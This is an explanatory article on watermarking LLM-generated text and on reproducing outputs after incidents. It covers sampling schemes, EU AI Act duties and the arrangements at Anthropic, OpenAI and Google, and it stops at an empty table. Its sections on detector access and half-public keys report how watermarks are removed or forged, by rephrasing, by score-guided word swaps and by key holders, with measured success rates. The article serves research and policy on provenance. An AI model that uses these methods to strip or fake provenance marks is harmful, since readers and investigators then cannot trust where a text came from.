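
Either set of scores changes the odds considerably, but both sets are equally likely, and the two resulting distributions average to exactly the original. Every set of scores has an opposite like this, so the tournament preserves the model's probabilities on average. This is only true with two competitors per match. Google DeepMind also describes a version with more competitors, which leaves a stronger mark but changes the probabilities even on average.

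To find the mark, a detector averages the scores of the text's tokens over all rounds. Unmarked text averages 0.5. In marked text, the winner of a match between two different tokens scores 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only when both tokens do. If the sampler draws the same token twice, the winner scores 1 half the time. The expected score for the first round is therefore $\tfrac34-\tfrac14\sum p_i^2$, which is about 0.66 for the weather words. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *More Haste, Less Speed*.

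Later rounds contribute less, because each round uses up some of the entropy. In the table, entropy falls from 1.65 bits to an average of 1.47 after one round. Chen and colleagues found that weakening each round can strengthen the overall mark. When they mixed 80% of each round's result with 20% of the probabilities from before it, the detection rate for 150-token texts from a small Llama model rose from 68.3% to 74.5%, at a false alarm rate of 0.01%.

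Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on live Gemini traffic. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared users' ratings of about 20 million responses. With the watermark, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller blind comparison, raters also showed no significant preference between watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions. This is good evidence that people don't notice the watermark when they read one answer at a time. Neither test could show whether the watermark made several answers to the same question too similar.

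It's less clear which method's mark is easier to detect. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's rule, mainly when entropy was low. Meta's team found the reverse, but used fewer tournament rounds and a simpler detector for SynthID-Text. Guo and colleagues, who were promoting neither method, detected more answers with Aaronson's rule in all 26 combinations of model and task they tried. However, they ran every model at temperature 1, where entropy is fairly high and Dathathri and colleagues had found little difference. Aaronson's rule therefore looks at least as easy to detect when entropy is high, though SynthID-Text may still be easier to detect when entropy is low.

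### What it means not to change the output

Developers often say that a watermark doesn't change the model's output. Dathathri and colleagues separate several meanings of this, from weak to strong.

The weakest concerns a single token. On average over the random numbers $r$, the sampler $\mathcal S$ must choose each token $v$ as often as the model's probabilities $p$ say it should:

$$\mathbb E_r\big[\Pr(\mathcal S(p,r)=v)\big]=p(v)$$

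Aaronson's rule and the two-competitor tournament both pass.

A stricter version concerns a whole response. For any prompt $x$ and response $y$, the probability of getting $y$, averaged over all possible keys $k$, must equal the unmarked model's probability:

$$\mathbb E_k\big[P_k(y\mid x)\big]=P(y\mid x)$$

A watermark can change the probabilities of whole texts even when each token keeps its original probability. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely at two points in a story. If the sampler always makes the same choice at both points, each word still has a 50% chance at each point, but the story can never use one of each.

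Stricter still, $K$ responses to the same prompt must be as independent of one another as $K$ unmarked ones:

$$\mathbb E_k\big[P_k(y_1,\dots,y_K\mid x)\big]=\prod_{i=1}^{K}P(y_i\mid x)$$

All three definitions average over keys, but a host may use one key for months. Under Aaronson's rule with a fixed key, the same context and the same probabilities always produce the same word. A key that favours "grey" after "today was cold and" will favour it every time.

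Undetectability in the cryptographers' sense is a stricter standard, because it must hold over any number of queries to a model whose key stays the same. SynthID-Text doesn't meet it. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a test that only sends prompts and looks for word preferences tied to the preceding tokens. The test reliably found SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, with a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs. Detecting a watermark isn't the same as reading or removing it. Still, Anthropic's assurance that readers can't detect the pattern in Claude's text shouldn't be taken to cover statistical tests.

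### Green lists change the odds instead

Another well-known family of watermarks doesn't meet even the weakest of these standards. The scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 uses a key and the preceding tokens to put a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, typically half, on a "green list". It then adds a fixed bonus to the raw score of every green token. Suppose the bonus is 2, and a word with a probability of 1% is green while its 99% rival isn't. The unlikely word's probability rises to about 7%, and nothing elsewhere fully makes up for that. The detector counts green tokens. If a share $g$ of $n$ tokens is green, the evidence in standard deviations is

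$$z=\frac{(g-\gamma)\,n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

so 120 green tokens out of 200 give about 2.8. The host can strengthen the mark by raising the bonus, at the cost of more distorted text. In terms of control, a green list works like a temperature setting: it changes the odds and leaves the random number alone. Whoever runs the sampler can still choose, predict or discard the draw.

### Repeated contexts within one response

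Keyed sampling causes a problem in the "grey" and "overcast" example whenever the same four tokens come up twice. The pseudorandom function then returns the same numbers, so similar probabilities lead to the same word. In a bad case, that word helps recreate the earlier context, which leads to the same next word, and the text starts to loop.

SynthID-Text prevents this through repeated-context masking. The sampler keeps a list of the contexts it has already used in the response. When a context repeats, the sampler draws the token with ordinary randomness instead of the key. No keyed number then influences two tokens in the same response, which is enough to meet the standard for whole responses. Masking weakens the mark slightly, because the masked tokens don't carry it.

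Sander and colleagues left masking out of their main tests because contexts of three or more tokens rarely repeat. Their results suggest this did little harm. At a temperature of 0.6, average accuracy over 12 benchmarks was 70.6% both with and without the watermark. Scores on coding tasks were about two points lower with the watermark, partly because some programs lacked a line that imports a standard tool. The team attributes the gap to chance, since reruns with other keys and random numbers varied by as much. People compared 6,000 pairs of answers and rated 79% of them as ties. In the rest, they preferred the marked version 643 times and the unmarked version 620 times.

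### Several responses to one prompt

If the sampler clears its list of used contexts after each response, the list doesn't prevent two responses to the same prompt from being identical. With Aaronson's rule and a fixed key, every response to a prompt starts from the same probabilities and the same random numbers, so the first token is always the same. Each later token then has the same context and is also the same, until a context repeats and the sampler switches to ordinary randomness. A user who presses "regenerate" may get the same answer again.

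A watermark can make a model's answers seem more reliable than they are without anyone noticing. Some applications ask a model the same question several times, take the most common answer, and treat the level of agreement as a sign of reliability. Guo and colleagues tested this with vLLM's built-in watermark, which uses Aaronson's rule. They drew ten answers to each of 600 trivia questions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. All ten answers were identical for 36% of the questions without the watermark and 99.9% with it.

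The accuracy of the most common answer fell only from 57.1% to 54.7%, but the level of agreement no longer indicated whether an answer was correct. Guo and colleagues measured how often a correct answer had more agreement behind it than an incorrect one, and this fell from 83% to 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. An insurer's chatbot that passes a question to a human when its answers disagree would almost never do so, because its answers would almost always agree.

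Longer answers often don't stay different from one another, because many applications require a fixed format. If every response must include the same label before its final answer, the last four tokens before that answer are always the same, so even responses with quite different reasoning get the same random numbers for the start of the answer. Guo and colleagues call such places "template funnels". vLLM has a setting that also switches off the key for contexts that overlap the prompt. This fixed the problem for short answers, but when the model had to use JSON, a common format with labelled fields, 91% of the questions still got ten identical responses.

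TextSeal's remedy is a second key. For each token, the sampler picks one of two keys at random, using the second with a probability $\alpha$ that is normally 0.1, and then applies Aaronson's rule. The detector doesn't know which key the sampler used, so it computes the score under both and takes a weighted average. If two responses reach the same context, they use the same key with probability

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2$$

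The probability that two responses use the same key is 0.82 in the normal setting and 0.5 when the sampler uses both keys equally. Two responses choosing between two equally likely options after the same context would ordinarily agree half the time. They always agree if the sampler has one key, while with two keys they agree 91% of the time in the normal setting and 75% of the time when the sampler uses both equally.

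The same $\theta$ also determines how many tokens the detector needs, which is about $1/\theta$ times as many as with one key. That means 22% more in the normal setting and twice as many with equal use of the two keys. Each gain in variety from using two keys therefore requires a fixed increase in tokens, and two keys can never remove more than half of the extra agreement. In Guo and colleagues' trivia test, the normal setting still gave ten identical answers for 69% of the questions.

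A host can make the responses fully independent by giving each one its own key, but the detector must then try every key. With ten keys, the detector runs ten tests, and each can raise a false alarm, so it has to raise its threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations to keep the overall rate at 1%. Alternatively, all the responses to a request can share one list of used contexts. The first response to reach a context uses the key there, and any other response that reaches it uses ordinary randomness. No keyed number is used twice, so the responses are exactly as independent as unmarked ones. But responses to the same prompt share many phrases, so many tokens go unmarked. In a test on school maths problems in JSON format, only 53% of the tokens that the detector scored carried the mark.

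Guo and colleagues propose SOLO, which keeps the shared list but makes each context more distinctive. A context consists of the last two tokens and two "anchors" from further back, one from 3 to 12 tokens earlier and one from 13 to 32 tokens earlier. To choose an anchor, the sampler converts each token in the range into a fixed number and picks the token with the lowest number. Two responses now share a context only if all four tokens match, so they interfere with each other less often. Most small edits leave the anchors unchanged because the same tokens still have the lowest numbers. SOLO raised the marked share from 53% to 68%.

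The table shows the results of that maths test for Qwen2.5-7B, with ten responses per problem and a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Method | Are the ten responses independent? | Keys to test | Marked responses detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's rule with one key | No | 1 | 51.6% |
| SynthID-Text | No | 1 | 42.1% |
| A different key for each response | Yes | 10 | 33.1% |
| Shared list with four-token contexts | Yes | 1 | 28.6% |
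| SOLO | Yes | 1 | 37.1% |

Full independence weakens detection even with SOLO, which missed nearly two-thirds of these short responses. SOLO still detected significantly more responses than separate keys did in 21 of the 26 combinations of model and task. Randomly replacing 10% of the tokens cut its detection rate in the maths test to only 14.6%. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and text from larger models may be easier or harder to mark.

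SOLO's guarantee also covers only the responses within one request. If a host returns only one answer per request, customers who want several have to repeat the request, and a SOLO sampler would start a new list of used contexts each time with the same key. To keep those answers independent, the host would have to remember used contexts across requests. Guo and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

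## Who holds the watermark key

Whoever holds the key to a text watermark can test any passage for the mark. They can also produce the mark, because the detector and the sampler compute the same random numbers. A company that wants outsiders to be able to check text must therefore either give them the key and trust them not to forge the mark, or keep the key, run the detector itself and ask them to trust its answers.

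A forger who has the key can watermark text she writes by hand. Wherever two words would do equally well, she computes the random number for each and keeps the word with the higher one. Under Aaronson's rule, those words score 1.5 on average instead of 1, exactly as if a watermarked model had chosen between two equally likely tokens. A passage of 90 such choices would have about a 98% chance of setting off a detector with a 1% false alarm rate. A real passage would have to be longer, since many words have no good substitute, but she could still blame Claude for a libel it never wrote. If she edited a text that Claude did write and kept the word with the lower number each time, she could hide its watermark from the detector.

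### What a detected mark proves

A detected mark shows that Claude was probably involved with a text at some point, and Anthropic doesn't promise more than that. The detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If Claude translates a novel, the whole translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word, even though the story is the novelist's. Proofreading may leave no detectable mark because Claude chooses only a few words.

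The mark also doesn't show that the model wrote any particular sentence. Someone with no key and no technical skill can insert a name or the word "not" into a marked answer. Most of the tokens still fit the key, so the detector still finds the mark, and the altered sentence seems to come from the model. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) calls this attack piggybacking.

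A negative result means even less, because the text may be too short, someone may have paraphrased it, or another company's model may have written it using a different key.

### What EU law requires, and of whom

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to ensure that the outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted by CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until December 2, and older text does not have to be marked, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. Deployers have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated text, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

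The marking duty may also fall on companies that didn't train the model. The European Commission lets a company sign its code for providers if the company puts a generative system into service under its own trademark. The insurer in the first section might therefore count as the provider of its chatbot, even though it has no access to the sampler. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* advises companies that build on Claude to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires of their products. With an open model such as Kimi K2, the insurer would have to ask the company hosting the model to switch a watermark on, because the developer doesn't run the sampler.

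Independent experts drew up the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which came out on June 10, 2026. Its first section covers marking and detection by providers, and its second labelling by deployers. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed by August 2, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The Code accepts watermarking as one way to mark content and commits signatories to providing a detection system.

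As a rule, the detection system must be free to use. It can be a program, an online service or a public standard that others build into their own tools, according to CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. The Code makes an exception for free-form text, where it treats watermark detection as one of the less reliable methods and restricts it to specialists, according to the law firm PLMJ. A company that keeps its text detector from the public is therefore following the Code.

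A May study from the European Commission (2026) evaluates marking techniques partly by how easily people can check a text and partly by how hard the mark is to learn and forge. Opening a detector to more people makes checking easier but can also make the mark easier to learn and forge, so it is difficult to settle who should have access.

### The arrangements at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic watermarks all text from supported models worldwide, whether customers use them through its own apps, its developer API, or AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Users can't turn the watermark off. Anthropic says it watermarks text globally because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

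The list of supported models now goes back to Claude Opus 3. Anthropic warns that text from six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. A deployer can therefore in effect opt out on these models by setting the temperature to zero. Opus 4.7 and later models don't allow that setting.

A sampler can't apply the watermark without the key, so if a cloud company runs Claude on its own servers, those servers must have either the key or access to a service that uses it to compute the random numbers. The security of those servers matters as much as the rules for using the detector, because anyone who steals the key can forge the watermark.

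Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use it. Selected businesses can also apply if they need to check their own Claude output to comply with the Act.

OpenAI announced a narrower arrangement on October 5, 2026. The company said that over the following weeks it would start marking text that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex write for eligible users in the EU. Developers who use OpenAI's models through the API can turn on the mark for selected models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

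This gives API customers a choice that Anthropic's customers don't have. OpenAI says it lets them decide how watermarking fits their own transparency obligations. A chatbot for European readers can therefore run on an OpenAI model without any mark because the deployer never turned it on. But a regional default leaves the mark off for most of the world's users, whose own law may not require it. A regional default is easier to apply in a company's own app than through an API, where a customer in one country may be writing for readers in another.

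OpenAI grants access to its text detector case by case, to researchers and expert organisations that apply. The detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark. According to Rijo, the company kept it off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a verification tool for images and audio that anyone can use.

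Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, and Information Age reports that Google uses SynthID, its family of watermarks, for most of the text its models generate. Google has also released SynthID-Text as open-source software, which other companies can run with their own keys. Others can't use this software to check text from Gemini, because Google keeps Gemini's key. The released detector can label text "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain".

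### How often OpenAI's detector finds the mark

OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, keeps the model's probabilities unchanged on average, as Aaronson's rule does. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), it attaches the keyed noise to groups of tokens rather than single tokens, and it limits how much of the entropy the watermark can use. As a result, repeated answers vary more, but the watermark is harder to detect.

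OpenAI tested its detector at a false alarm rate of 1%. For text about psychology, Rijo reports, it detected the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was "substantially lower" for subjects such as mathematics, where the model has less freedom in its choice of words. When 25% of the words were changed, the detector found the watermark in only 17% of passages.

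One would expect such a steep fall from a watermark that computes its numbers from preceding tokens. OpenAI may use a different context length, but with Aaronson's groups of five, a token still fits the key only if it and the four tokens before it are unchanged. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, about $0.75^5\approx24\%$ of the tokens in the text still fit. Paraphrasing a whole passage usually weakens the watermark even more.

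Nemecek and colleagues got lower detection rates for SynthID-Text on two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At the same false alarm rate, they detected 39% of 200-token passages and 56 to 59% of 400-token passages. This doesn't show textGrain is better, because they used a simple detector that only averages the scores, and the models and texts were different. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat SynthID-Text and the other methods in its own comparison, but it gave no figures for that comparison.

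Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for accusing anyone. Suppose a university checks 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each, and a marked model wrote 500 of them. At OpenAI's rates, the detector would catch about 400 of these and wrongly flag about 95 of the other 9,500, so roughly one flag in five would be false. If the model had written only 50 of the answers, most flags would be false. A stricter threshold would prevent most false accusations, but the detector would miss more marked answers.

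### Whether anyone should be able to run a detector

Companies keep detectors private largely because attackers could use them to remove or forge the mark. Milis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, measured how much a public detector would help attackers. They generated 1,000 answers with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tried to remove the mark from them. They also tried to add the mark to 1,000 answers written by people. The detector's false alarm rate was one in a thousand.

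Attackers could rephrase the whole text with another model or replace some of its words. If they could see every token's score, they could find the word that contributed most to the mark and swap it for one that contributed less, or do the reverse to forge the mark. If they could see only a yes-or-no answer, they could try stronger and stronger changes until the answer changed. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Aaronson's rule with a single key.

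| What the attacker sees | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by changing up to 10% of words | Forgery by rephrasing | Forgery by changing up to 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Yes or no | 81.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Every token's score | 99.9% | 72.2% | 20.8% | 56.3% |

Publishing token scores is clearly a bad idea. Forgery almost never worked without a detector, but with token scores it succeeded more than half the time, and 78.6% of the time against a green-list watermark. Publishing an overall p-value (the chance that unmarked text would score as high) is about as risky, because an attacker can change one word, see how the p-value moves and work out roughly what that word contributed.

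A yes-or-no detector is much safer. It made rephrasing attacks somewhat more successful and let attackers change the text less, but forgery still hardly ever worked. Each attempt also requires a query, so the company could slow attackers down by limiting their queries. These findings weaken the security argument against a public yes-or-no detector, but they don't address OpenAI's worry that people will misread the detector's results.

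Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release detectors that report a score, so that outsiders can measure error rates and test claims about editing. Auditors need scores for that, but anonymous members of the public could use them to forge the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues also mention giving scores only to accredited parties, which fits the evidence better.

### Publishing half of the key

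Milis and colleagues propose a compromise based on TextSeal, Meta's two-key watermark. In their scheme, the sampler uses the two keys equally often, and the company lets the public test for one key while keeping the other private. The company's own detector still averages the scores from both keys.

The private key also helps the company notice tampering. In text that nobody has tampered with, the scores under the two keys should differ only by chance, whether or not the text carries the mark. The company therefore computes

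$$T=S_{\text{public}}-S_{\text{private}}$$

A forger who knows the public key raises the first score but not the second, which makes $T$ too large. Someone removing the mark makes $T$ too small. To decide how large a gap is suspicious, the company repeatedly flips the signs of the individual tokens' differences at random and adds them up again. If almost none of these totals are as extreme as $T$, the company treats the text as tampered with.

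A rough calculation shows how this limits forgery. A human-written text of 200 tokens scores about 200 under each key, with a standard deviation of about 14. The average of the two scores has a standard deviation of 10, and their difference has one of 20. At a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, the company's detector detects the watermark when the average is about 31 points above 200, and the tampering test flags the text when the scores differ by about 62 or more. A forger who can raise only the public score must add 62 points to raise the average by 31, which also makes the scores differ by 62. Whether she passes both tests then depends on chance variation in the private score, which she can't see.

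In the experiments, forgers with full access to the public key changed up to 20% of the words and aimed for a carefully chosen public score. They fooled both tests 44.7% of the time, but only 28.8% of the time when they pushed the public score higher. Full access helped less with removing the watermark, because rephrasing without any detector already worked 80.7% of the time. The best informed attack raised that to 98.7%. When the public detector gave only yes-or-no answers, attackers did about as well as without it.

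A success rate of 44.7% is still worrying if a forged mark could get someone sued or fired. Forgers with full access fooled the public detector almost every time, and only the company can run the tampering test, so a journalist who relied on the public detector would believe the forgery until the company corrected her. Splitting the key lets more people run routine checks, but the company still settles disputes.

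The split also makes the watermark harder to detect. Compared with a single-key detector, the company's own detector needs about twice as much text, and the public detector, which gets only half the signal per token, needs about four times as much.

Forgery doesn't always require a key or a detector. Milis and colleagues also tested attacks that learn a watermark's pattern from a large collection of marked text. These attacks forged the mark on most texts when the random numbers depended on the two preceding tokens, but succeeded at most 3% of the time when the numbers depended on three. Cryptographers have designed marks that anyone can check but only the key holder can make. These would solve the problem, but according to Milis and colleagues, none is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

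### Marks that could identify a user

If a company uses one key for all its users, the watermark shows which company's model was involved but not who was using it. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key contains anything that could reveal a user, an organisation or a conversation. A company could choose to use its key differently, so that the watermark did identify users.

A company can identify users by giving each customer a separate key, then testing a text against every key to see which one fits. With a million customers, each test would need a false alarm rate of one in 100 million to keep the overall rate at 1%. In the earlier example of even choices between two tokens, the detector would then need about 165 tokens, up from 27, to catch half of marked passages. A few paragraphs could be enough to identify one customer among a million.

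Another way is to put a message in the watermark. *CertMark* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) feeds the message into the pseudorandom function together with the key and the preceding tokens, so different messages produce different random numbers. The paper suggests that a message might contain a user identifier or a model version, for example.

CertMark splits the message into chunks, and the preceding tokens determine which chunk each new token carries. A 20-bit account number, enough for about a million accounts, could consist of four chunks of five bits. The decoder tries all 32 possible values for each chunk, which makes 128 tests instead of a million. The correct value tends to score high, while each wrong value scores like unmarked text. If the best value for a chunk of $k$ bits scores $S$ over $n$ tokens, the chance of a score that high among the wrong values is at most

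$$\hat\delta=(2^k-1)\Pr[\Gamma(n,1)\ge S]$$

where $\Gamma(n,1)$ is the gamma distribution that unmarked text follows. If this bound is above a limit chosen in advance, the decoder returns nothing. Such a limit matters when a wrong answer would accuse the wrong person. It covers only chance errors, though, and someone who had the key could write a text that carried another customer's number.

Averaged over random keys, text from CertMark has exactly the same distribution as unmarked text, whatever message is hidden in it. This is good for quality, but it means a user can't tell from reading an answer whether it contains her account number. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no outside test can show whether a company uses one key or a different one for each customer.

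Statistical tests can reveal which words a watermark favours after a given context, as the test on SynthID-Text in the previous section did. An outsider with two accounts could, in principle, send many identical prompts from both and compare the preferences. If the preferences differed consistently, the accounts would probably have different keys. If they matched, the accounts would probably share a key, but the company could still be using special keys for a few other customers. Ruling that out requires an audit of how the company creates, assigns and stores its keys, which Nemecek and colleagues recommend.

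A shared key also doesn't make users anonymous to the company. If the company stores conversations, it can search them for a disputed passage and find the account. Those records may be gone after 30 days, though, while an account number in the text would last as long as the text.

### The arguments over compulsory marking

Little evidence supports the loudest complaint after Anthropic's announcement in August, that a watermark would spoil Claude's writing and especially its code. Nemecek and colleagues generated answers to 500 prompts with and without SynthID-Text, and also compared two unmarked answers made with different seeds. They measured quality by perplexity, which is how hard the text is for another model to predict. The watermark changed perplexity by only 0.3% on each model, no more than chance could explain.

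In the programming test, the watermark lowered Llama's share of correct programs from 63.8% to 60.7%, while Gemma's went from 61.4% to 61.8%. Llama's loss is small but real. These results don't show whether watermarking makes Claude's or Gemini's answers worse, and neither Anthropic nor Google has released matched answers with and without the watermark.

Code raises a more serious problem for the law. The detector in these tests did barely better than chance on code, which gives the model few free choices and is often short. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the watermark where only one output would be correct. A company can therefore watermark its models as promised and still produce a great deal of text that nobody can detect, and outsiders don't know how much.

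The best argument against compulsory marking is that people can evade it. Simple rephrasing removed the mark from most texts in the experiments of Milis and colleagues, without any access to a detector. A removal tool published on the software site GitHub within days of Anthropic's announcement collected more than 10,000 stars in a week, although nobody had shown that it worked. Milis and colleagues found that its useful part amounts to the same kind of rephrasing. The watermark researcher Jonas Geiping told Search Engine Journal that a long document needs more than a light edit, because enough of the original wording has to be replaced. But a student or propagandist who is determined to hide the use of AI can usually do it, or can run an open model with no watermark, so the people who remain easy to detect are mostly those who weren't trying to hide it.

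The mark can still be useful when nobody is trying to evade it. A publisher could check what its contractors send in, and researchers could estimate how much of the web came from particular models. The alternative is software that guesses from style. OpenAI withdrew one such tool in 2023 because of its low accuracy, and others have flagged non-native English writers too often. A watermark detector uses the key to look for a pattern in the text, and the company can set its false alarm rate in advance, at least for text that contains no marked passages.

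If each company can choose whether to mark its text, one that does may lose customers to rivals that don't. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it, and some Claude users cancelled their subscriptions over Anthropic's. Making marking compulsory for all companies removes much of that disadvantage, though the rule can't reach everyone who runs an open model privately.

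This is a reasonable argument for requiring the mark, but a poor one for punishing people whose text appears to carry it. Someone whose own writing sets off a detector can currently challenge the result only through the company that made the detector and holds the key. Nemecek and colleagues want published error rates, accredited auditors and a way to dispute results without relying solely on the company. They also want a shared interface for submitting a text to every company's detector, because each detector recognises only its own company's mark. The Code requires none of this, but Article 50(7) allows the Commission to impose binding common rules if the Code proves inadequate.

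## Reproducing an output after an incident

A watermark can link a text to a company's models, but after an incident an investigator usually needs to know more. Suppose a customer of the insurer in the first section has a screenshot of the chatbot telling her that her policy covers flood damage. The policy doesn't, and she has already hired a builder. The insurer will want to know whether the chatbot wrote this, whether it would write it again, and how often it tells customers the same thing.

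The stored conversation is the obvious evidence that the chatbot wrote the answer. If someone disputes that record, an investigator can check it by rerunning the model with the original seed, if the host kept it. A word-for-word match on a long answer is close to conclusive, because a wrong seed would almost never reproduce it. Fresh samples can't settle the dispute, because the chatbot may be capable of writing the answer without having written it that day, and a long answer rarely comes out the same way twice.

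Replaying an output with the same random numbers helps an engineer trace a mistake to a particular token. The next customer will get different random numbers, though, so the engineer needs fresh samples to learn what that customer is likely to read and how often the mistake occurs. A perfect replay can't be used to measure the rate, because it reproduces even a one-in-a-million answer every time.

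Replaying the same random numbers is also a poor way to test a fix. Suppose the random number 0.79 produced "cloudy" in the weather example, where that word's stretch ends at 0.8. If a new instruction moves that end to 0.78, the same number produces "rainy", although "cloudy" is almost as likely as before. Similarly, the insurer could add an irrelevant sentence to its instructions, replay the flood question, get a correct answer and wrongly conclude that it had fixed the problem.

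### Why the same seed can give different text

Reproducing an output requires the same probabilities as well as the same random numbers, and computers don't always calculate the same probabilities twice. They store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4, depending on how it groups the additions. If it works from left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The other two 4s are lost the same way, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 and 8, which make 1,008, and it rounds that to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,012. Real chips usually keep more digits while adding, but a language model does an enormous number of additions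 for each token.

The order of addition changes because servers process many customers' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone in its batch, the chip has spare processors, so two of them add one pair each and the chip combines the results. When the batch holds four requests, there is enough work to occupy the processors, so one processor adds all four numbers from left to right. The customer's probabilities therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the server.

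A server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a customer can't arrange that because she doesn't control anyone else's requests. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He argues against another explanation engineers often give, that outputs vary because a chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order. A graphics chip that repeats the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time, and the usual calculations in a language model don't depend on which processor finishes first.

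Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that changing the batch size or the type or number of graphics chips could change a model's responses significantly. The effect was largest in reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer.

A tiny change in the probabilities usually has no visible effect, because it changes the chosen token only if the random number lies next to a boundary between two tokens. Suppose rounding moves each of the three boundaries in the weather example by 0.0001. The random number then has about a 0.03% chance of falling between the old and new positions of a boundary, which would change the chosen token. Over 1,000 tokens like this one, the chance of at least one change is about 26%.

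One changed token can affect every token after it, as with the jokes about dogs in the first section. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM-42* by running 350 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first one at a time and then on a server that batched requests. In most of the answers they charted, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, the second usually followed almost immediately.

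A replay that matches the recorded text for 300 tokens and then diverges is still good evidence that the system wrote the text. Investigators can avoid the divergence by feeding the recorded text to the model and checking each draw separately.

### Eighty answers at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab showed how much a model's outputs can vary without random numbers. It gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. Temperature zero involves no random draws, so the answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

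All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The two continuations must have been so close in probability that rounding could put either one ahead. Later near-ties split the answers further.

The company then replaced the routines that add long lists of numbers with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order however many requests share the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The change made the server slower because it could no longer use the fastest way to divide the work. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

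Batching can occasionally change whether a model refuses a dangerous request. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* reports a real change in behaviour in about 0.16% of comparisons, after a closer review ruled out most of the apparent changes. In a follow-up that reran 55 suspected cases, the change recurred in 22 on standard vLLM and in none with batch-invariant routines. So if a model refuses a request on a quiet test server, an investigator can't rule out that it complied on a busy one, although this should be rare.

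### Deterministic modes in 2026

Hosts of open models can now switch on this kind of protection, but they have to do so before the incident. A host that turns it on afterwards can repeat its new runs exactly but may still fail to reproduce the old one.

vLLM doesn't guarantee reproducible results by default, because that would make it slower. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the only way to get them on a live server is to turn on batch invariance, and even then they hold only for the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as a beta in late November 2026. Its developers had tested it on a few dozen models, including DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS.

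SGLang, a rival program, has had a deterministic mode since September 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. The mode is off by default, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*. Customers can send a seed with each request; otherwise, the mode uses 42.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested how well these modes work. Besides changing the batch, a server can read a long prompt in one go or in chunks, and it can reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began the same way. It also uses different routines for reading the text it is given and for writing new text. The team varied each of these on one Nvidia H200 chip and checked whether the model's raw scores stayed the same to the last bit. The table combines the four kinds of test, for a total of 784 comparisons per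 model. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative sets of routines for one part of the calculation.

| Program and mode | Routines | Llama 3.1 8B: exact matches | Gemma 3 4B: exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
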